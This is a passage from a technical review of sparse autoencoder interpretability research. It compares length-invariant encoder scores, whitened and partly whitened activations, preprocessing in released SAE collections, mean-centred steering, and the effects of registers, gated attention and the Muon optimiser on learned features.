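Another approach leaves the activations unchanged and alters how the SAE detects features. An ordinary encoder computes the dot product $w_i\cdot x = \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(w_i, x)$, so a token with a longer vector gets higher scores for every latent it points towards. But the model's next block normalises the vector first and sees mostly its direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

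$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x_c\rVert^{a}\cos(x_c, w_i) + b_i,$$

where $x_c$ is the activation after subtracting the SAE's decoder bias, and $a$, $b$ and $b_i$ are learned. With $a = 1$ this is essentially the ordinary score, and with $a = 0$ length has no effect.

Both kinds of SAE were trained on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. The learned exponent $a$ was about 0.26, so a vector ten times as long gets a score only 1.8 times as high. When each latent had its own exponent, none exceeded 0.5.

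Both SAEs explained about 77 per cent of the variance, but they learned different latents. Across eight classification tasks, the best single latent was right 66.7 per cent of the time with the ordinary score and 80.8 per cent of the time with the new one. About 87 per cent of the ordinary SAE's latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained with separate exponents, and 86 per cent of those latents' activations were on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. When the researchers used only latents that both SAEs had learned, the gap in accuracy shrank from 14.9 to 2.0 points.

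The equal reconstruction scores may be misleading, however. Naihin and Stambler report that the ordinary SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals on the longest quarter of tokens. The squared error on such a token would be at least $8.5^2 \approx 72$ times the token's squared length. An SAE with errors that large could explain 77 per cent of the total variance only if a few extreme tokens held nearly all of it. That is plausible, because Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 99.1 per cent in layer 18 of the base Qwen3-8B model. The two SAEs could therefore have the same total score and still differ greatly on ordinary tokens. The model's predictions changed about equally little when either SAE's output replaced the activations, which is better evidence that the SAEs are comparable.

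Length also seems to contribute to dead latents. SAE training often includes an extra loss that gives dead latents a gradient. With this loss, almost no latents died under either score. In shorter runs without it, 61 to 83 per cent of the ordinary SAE's latents were dead, depending on the layer, even though its bias started near the centre of the activations. When each latent had its own exponent, 28 to 72 per cent were dead.

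The new score doesn't help everywhere. The ordinary score was 3.5 points better at detecting sentiment, and the new score's average gain in Gemma-2-2B was only 3.4 points. In the deeper layers of Pythia and Falcon, which use LayerNorm, the new score lost its advantage. Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm passes more information about length to the next block, but they didn't test this directly.

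## Sparse autoencoders on whitened activations and outlier-free models

Bypassing PC1 removes one dominant direction but leaves the variance uneven across the rest, whereas whitening gives every direction the same variance. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whether SAEs learn better features from whitened activations than from ordinary ones, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

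### Whitening and its inverse

Before training each SAE, Sarawatula and Klindt estimated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from a sample of activations. They wrote $\Sigma = EDE^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and $D$ holds their variances $\lambda_i$. Whitening and its inverse are then

$$y = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu), \qquad x = \mu + E D^{1/2} y.$$

A small constant added to each variance prevents division by numbers close to zero. The SAE encodes and reconstructs $y$, and the sparsity penalty applies to its latents. Before computing the reconstruction error, however, they convert the output back to the original coordinates:

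$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)^2.$$

An SAE trained this way therefore has the same error term as an ordinary one, without the inverse-variance weighting derived earlier, but its latents are scaled differently. If the dictionary directions have length one in the whitened space, a latent of strength 1 along a component with a standard deviation of 10 corresponds to a length of 10 in the original activation. The L1 penalty and TopK then act on latent strengths measured in standard deviations instead of length.

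The whitening is approximate because the samples were small. For Gemma-2-2B, Sarawatula and Klindt estimated 2,304 variances from 32,768 vectors. Even if the true variances were all equal and the vectors were independent, the estimates would range from about 0.54 to 1.60 times the true value.

### When the sparsest dictionary is the wrong one

To explain why whitening might help, Sarawatula and Klindt simulated a case with two features in two dimensions. They mixed two heavy-tailed sources with a random matrix to produce 10,000 points, and tried about a million dictionaries, each a pair of unit vectors at different angles. For each dictionary, they measured sparsity by the average magnitude of the latents and accuracy by how closely the dictionary's directions matched the true ones. Sparsity and accuracy peaked at the same angles after whitening, but not before.

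A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose two features have directions 20 degrees apart, and each is independently active on 40 per cent of tokens, with strength +1 or −1. Describing the activations with the true directions gives an average L1 penalty of 0.80 per token. A wrong dictionary, with one direction halfway between the features and the other perpendicular to it, gives a lower penalty of 0.74. Whitening makes the two feature directions perpendicular. At the same overall scale, the penalty for the true directions is still 0.80, but the penalty for the corresponding wrong dictionary rises to 0.91.

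The advantage depends on how often the features are active. In this example, the true directions beat the wrong dictionary even without whitening if each feature is active on less than 27 per cent of tokens, and most of the features that SAEs are used to find are far rarer. The simulation is a poor guide to rare features in superposition, because its sources were almost always nonzero and did not outnumber the dimensions.

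### Results on language models

Sarawatula and Klindt trained SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens. They used three penalty strengths for ReLU SAEs and either 80 or 160 active latents for TopK. These settings give 20 pairs of SAEs with and without whitening, or 40 SAEs in all, although the paper counts 40 configurations before pairing. They scored the SAEs on five measures from SAEBench, a standard set of tests:

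- The prediction score compares the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions with its normal loss. A score of 1 means that the reconstructions do no damage.
- Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reproduces.
- Sparse probing is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the single most useful latent, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. The score is higher if deleting 20 latents linked to the cue makes the classifier rely on the profession instead.
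- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes 20 latents linked to one class. The score is higher if this harms the classifier for that class and spares the classifiers for other classes.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
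| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening raised sparse probing scores by more than five points for both ReLU and TopK SAEs and lowered explained variance by about 5 per cent. For ReLU SAEs, it also raised SCR by 54 per cent and TPP by 372 per cent. For TopK SAEs, the changes in SCR and TPP were not statistically significant.

The probing result is the most convincing because it appears in both designs. The large percentage gains for ReLU SAEs start from very low scores, and even with whitening these SAEs scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on SCR and TPP. The ReLU comparison also fixed the penalty strength rather than the number of active latents. Whitening changes the scale of the latents, so the same penalty can leave more or fewer of them active, which could account for part of the gain. TopK SAEs, which fix the number of active latents, showed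 little of the gain in SCR and TPP.

The benchmark is another reason for caution. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Chanin that found that several such measures were noisy and sometimes failed to track the recovery of known features.

Whitening also includes centring, which can prevent dead latents on its own. This effect may matter little in language models, since Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents in GPT-2. But Sarawatula and Klindt used other models and didn't test centring alone.

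### Why reconstruction gets worse

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction suffers because whitening gives equal importance to all directions, including some that contain only noise. This could happen in a TopK SAE. Suppose a token has a value of 10 along a component with a standard deviation of 10, and 0.2 along a noisy component with a standard deviation of 0.1. In whitened units, these values are 1 and 2. An SAE that can keep only the larger value would keep the noise, leaving a squared error of 100 in the original units. Without whitening, it would keep the first value and leave a squared error of 0.04.

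The explanation doesn't fit ReLU SAEs as the paper describes them. If $c$ is the whitened value along a component with variance $\sigma^2$, a lone latent $z$ minimises

$$\sigma^2(c-z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad \text{so} \qquad z = c - \frac{\lambda}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.02$, the penalty shrinks the latent by a full standard deviation if the variance is 0.01, but by almost nothing if the variance is 100. It would therefore suppress directions with little variance, whether or not they were noise. Whitening would give all directions equal importance in a ReLU SAE only if the loss measured errors in whitened units.

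### Partial whitening

Delisle and Tan tried a gentler version in their study of massive activations. They added a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance to every variance before dividing:

$$y_i = \frac{v_i\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1.$$

A component with variance $\lambda_i$ then has variance $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\epsilon)$. PC1's variance becomes almost exactly 1, while directions with very little variance keep a small variance, which limits the noise.

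How much this evens out the components other than PC1 depends on the model. In GPT-2, their average variance is about $4\times10^{-5}\lambda_1$, which becomes 0.3. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it is about $3\times10^{-7}\lambda_1$, which becomes only 0.003, so the operation mostly shrinks PC1 and leaves the other components in roughly their old proportions, much like the PC1 bypass.

The next table compares TopK SAEs that each use 64 coefficients, counting the bypassed PC1 value as one of them. Prediction loss is the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions.

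| Model | Unexplained outside PC1: ordinary | Bypass | Partly whitened | Prediction loss: ordinary | Bypass | Partly whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 4.114 | 4.116 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.1% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 3.196 | 3.184 | 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 2.505 | 2.465 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 3.042 | 3.036 | 3.041 |

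Partial whitening made a large difference only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the bypass worked almost as well. Total error rose in all four models, by 5 to 13 per cent in three of them and to 2.4 times its ordinary value in Qwen-2.5-7B. Explained variance can therefore drop after whitening even when everything outside PC1 is reconstructed better. The drop that Sarawatula and Klindt measured may matter less than it seems to, but their prediction scores also fell. Delisle and Tan's whitening experiment measured reconstruction and prediction loss, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the gain in probing.

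### Normalisation in released SAEs

The main public collections of SAEs use simpler preprocessing. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) multiplied all activations from a given place in the model by a single number that made their average squared length 1. This lets the same training settings work in different layers. Unlike whitening, it preserves the ratios between the variances in different directions and the size of the offset relative to the variation, so a dominant PC1 remains just as dominant.

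*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the collection of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, discarded extremely long vectors during training. Gao and colleagues instead scaled each token's vector to length one. This scaling can worsen results when PC1 is large at nearly every token. In Delisle and Tan's tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the unexplained share outside PC1 from 32 to 47 per cent.

McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few SAEs with a loss that takes the model's predictions into account:

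$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1+\beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL} + 10^{-8}}.$$

Here MSE is the squared reconstruction error, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the reconstruction changes the predicted probabilities. The factor $\alpha$ puts the two terms on the same scale, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. An error along a direction the model ignores adds nothing to the KL term, regardless of how the variance is distributed. Sarawatula and Klindt similarly propose addressing the noise problem by replacing the reconstruction error with the model's prediction loss.

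### Whitening applied to concept directions

The same matrix operation appears in work on single concepts. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) asked how to measure the angle between two concept directions. Subtracting the row for "king" in the unembedding matrix from the row for "queen" gives one such direction. The model's predictions don't determine the angle between two of these directions, because the unembedding can compensate for a stretch of the final representation.

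Park, Choe and Veitch choose angles so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, are perpendicular. Their causal inner product is

$$\langle a, b\rangle = a^\top\,\text{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,b,$$

where the covariance is over all tokens in the vocabulary, each counted once. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the unembedding rows. Suppose the rows have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two concepts have directions $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$. Their ordinary cosine is 0.98. Whitening turns them into $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. In the paper's experiments on Llama 2, independent concepts were close to perpendicular under this inner product.

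Whitening for an SAE and the causal inner product apply the same operation to different vectors. SAE whitening uses activations over running text, so common words count more, while the causal inner product uses the vocabulary, so an obscure token counts as much as "the". The argument also applies only to the vector that the unembedding multiplies, for the same reason that Hu and colleagues' related proposal does.

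Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, extends the idea to earlier layers by measuring a change $\delta$ in an activation by its effect on the predictions:

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top\,\text{Cov}_p(w)\,J.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the final representation responds to a small change at the chosen layer, and $\text{Cov}_p(w)$ weights each token by its predicted probability. Because $J$ includes the normalisation steps, this measure remains valid at the network's middle layers. In 99 tests on 11 models, the actual change in predictions was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the estimate. Picozzi reports that replacing ordinary distances with this measure improved steering and dictionary learning, among other uses.

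Concept directions can also suffer from a shared offset. Steering means adding a vector to the activations to push a model's output toward some property. The simplest choice is the average activation over texts with that property, but this average also contains the mean of all activations. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, subtract that mean:

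$$v = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{target texts}] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

They found that this improved steering, for instance toward a particular genre of story. In the earlier example with one coordinate fixed at 100, suppose the target texts shift the average by 3 along some other direction. The steering vector's cosine with that direction is only 0.03 without centring, but 1 with it. The offset also cancels if researchers instead subtract the average over texts with the opposite property.

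Mean-centring doesn't fix uneven variance. If activations have a standard deviation of 100 along one direction, the average of 100 independent samples is typically off by 10 in that direction, more than three times the shift of 3 in the example. In that case, leaving outlier dimensions out of the steering vector would help more than centring.

### A vision model trained without massive activations

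All these methods correct the activations of a finished model. One could instead train a model without outliers and see whether its features are easier to find. Delisle and Tan made this comparison in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The ordinary model stores intermediate results at background patches of the image, which produces massive activations. A second version was trained with registers, extra tokens that contain no part of the image and give the model somewhere else to store these results. Delisle and Tan also added a register to the ordinary model without retraining it.

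They trained SAEs with 6,144 latents on layer 8 of each model, with three random seeds, and counted shared latents as before.

| Model | PC1 share | Unexplained in total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DINOv2 | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary, PC1 bypassed | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Ordinary, register added later | 4.0% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 13.8% |
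| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Without massive activations, the total score became a reliable measure of reconstruction because it no longer masked the error outside PC1. But the SAEs didn't reconstruct the activations outside PC1 any better, and fewer latents recurred between runs. These results don't establish that registers make features harder to find, because bypassing PC1 in the ordinary model also lowered the share of recurring latents, and the typical best match between runs was closer in the model with registers (a median cosine of 0.48, compared with 0.40). The SAEs were also trained on only 512 images, and the comparison didn't test whether people could interpret the latents.

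### Indirect evidence from language models

For language models, the closest comparison uses linear probes instead of SAEs. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one whose gated attention suppresses massive activations. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer of both models to predict the next token. In layers 8 to 28, where the ordinary model has massive activations, its probes did much worse than the gated model's.

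They then standardised each coordinate before training the probes, which removed the gap without changing which functions a linear probe can represent. Both models therefore contained a similar amount of linearly readable information about the next token, and massive activations had only made the probes hard to train. In ordinary gradient descent, the learning rate has to be small enough for the direction with the largest variance, which slows learning along the others. If one direction has a variance of 10,000 and another a variance of 1, the error along the second shrinks by at most 0.02 per cent per step, so reducing it by two thirds takes more than 5,000 steps.

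This suggests that rescaling an ordinary model's activations can provide much of the benefit of training without outliers, at least for linear probes. However, predicting the next token is a narrow test, because two models could make information about the next token equally available while organising their other features differently.

*Qwen-Scope* offers a looser comparison. It trains SAEs on seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, using nearly the same procedure for all of them. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, which cuts the share of attention on the first token from about 47 to 5 per cent. The Qwen team found extreme activations most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, neither of which belongs to the gated series. Almost all the SAEs in both series had a negligible number of dead latents.

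The two series also differ in other ways, so gating may not be the only cause. The collection would still allow a useful test because its SAEs for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have about 64,000 latents on 4,096-dimensional activations, and both are available with 50 or 100 active latents. Researchers could compare how often these latents recur, or how well single latents detect known properties. A cleaner test would use the OrthoAdam or Outlier-Safe Pre-Training models, since each has an Adam-trained counterpart.

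GPT-OSS is less suitable because it isn't free of outliers. Qiu and colleagues classed it as having residual sinks but no massive activations, whereas *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) reports massive activations at the first token. The learned sink in GPT-OSS lets a head reduce its attention to real tokens, but the sink has no value vector, so the model may still use the first token to supply a fixed bias.

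### Features learned with Muon

Two studies from 2026 examine whether Muon changes the features a network learns, as well as its outliers. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 124 and 354 million parameters with Muon and with Adam, using the same data and training budget for each. The Muon models predicted corrupted text better and adapted better to new tasks. Linear classifiers trained on their hidden layers also separated the correct answer from the alternatives by a wider margin.

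The Muon models' representations had a higher effective rank, meaning they spread more evenly over many directions. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign of more diverse features. Smaller outliers would also raise the effective rank, even if the features were the same.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives another reason not to equate high effective rank with good features. In simple linear networks, gradient descent learns the components of a task one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified version of Muon learns them all at once. Learning a component of strength $s$ takes time proportional to $1/s$ with gradient descent and $\sqrt{s}$ with the simplified Muon.

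They then trained a small linear network with seven input sources and seven output sources. All shared the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors, but training included only 14 of the 49 possible input-output source pairings. With SGD, the network learned the shared mapping and handled the other pairings correctly. Its hidden layer had a rank of about four, as the task requires. With the simplified Muon, the network memorised the pairings it had seen and failed on the others, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

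If a language model did something similar, an SAE might find several latents for what could have been one general feature. This is speculative because the experiment used a toy network and compared Muon with SGD rather than Adam. Muon's tendency to learn features together also helped in some cases. In an image task where a single pixel revealed the answer, Muon learned to recognise the digits better than SGD when the pixel was bright, but worse when it was faint.
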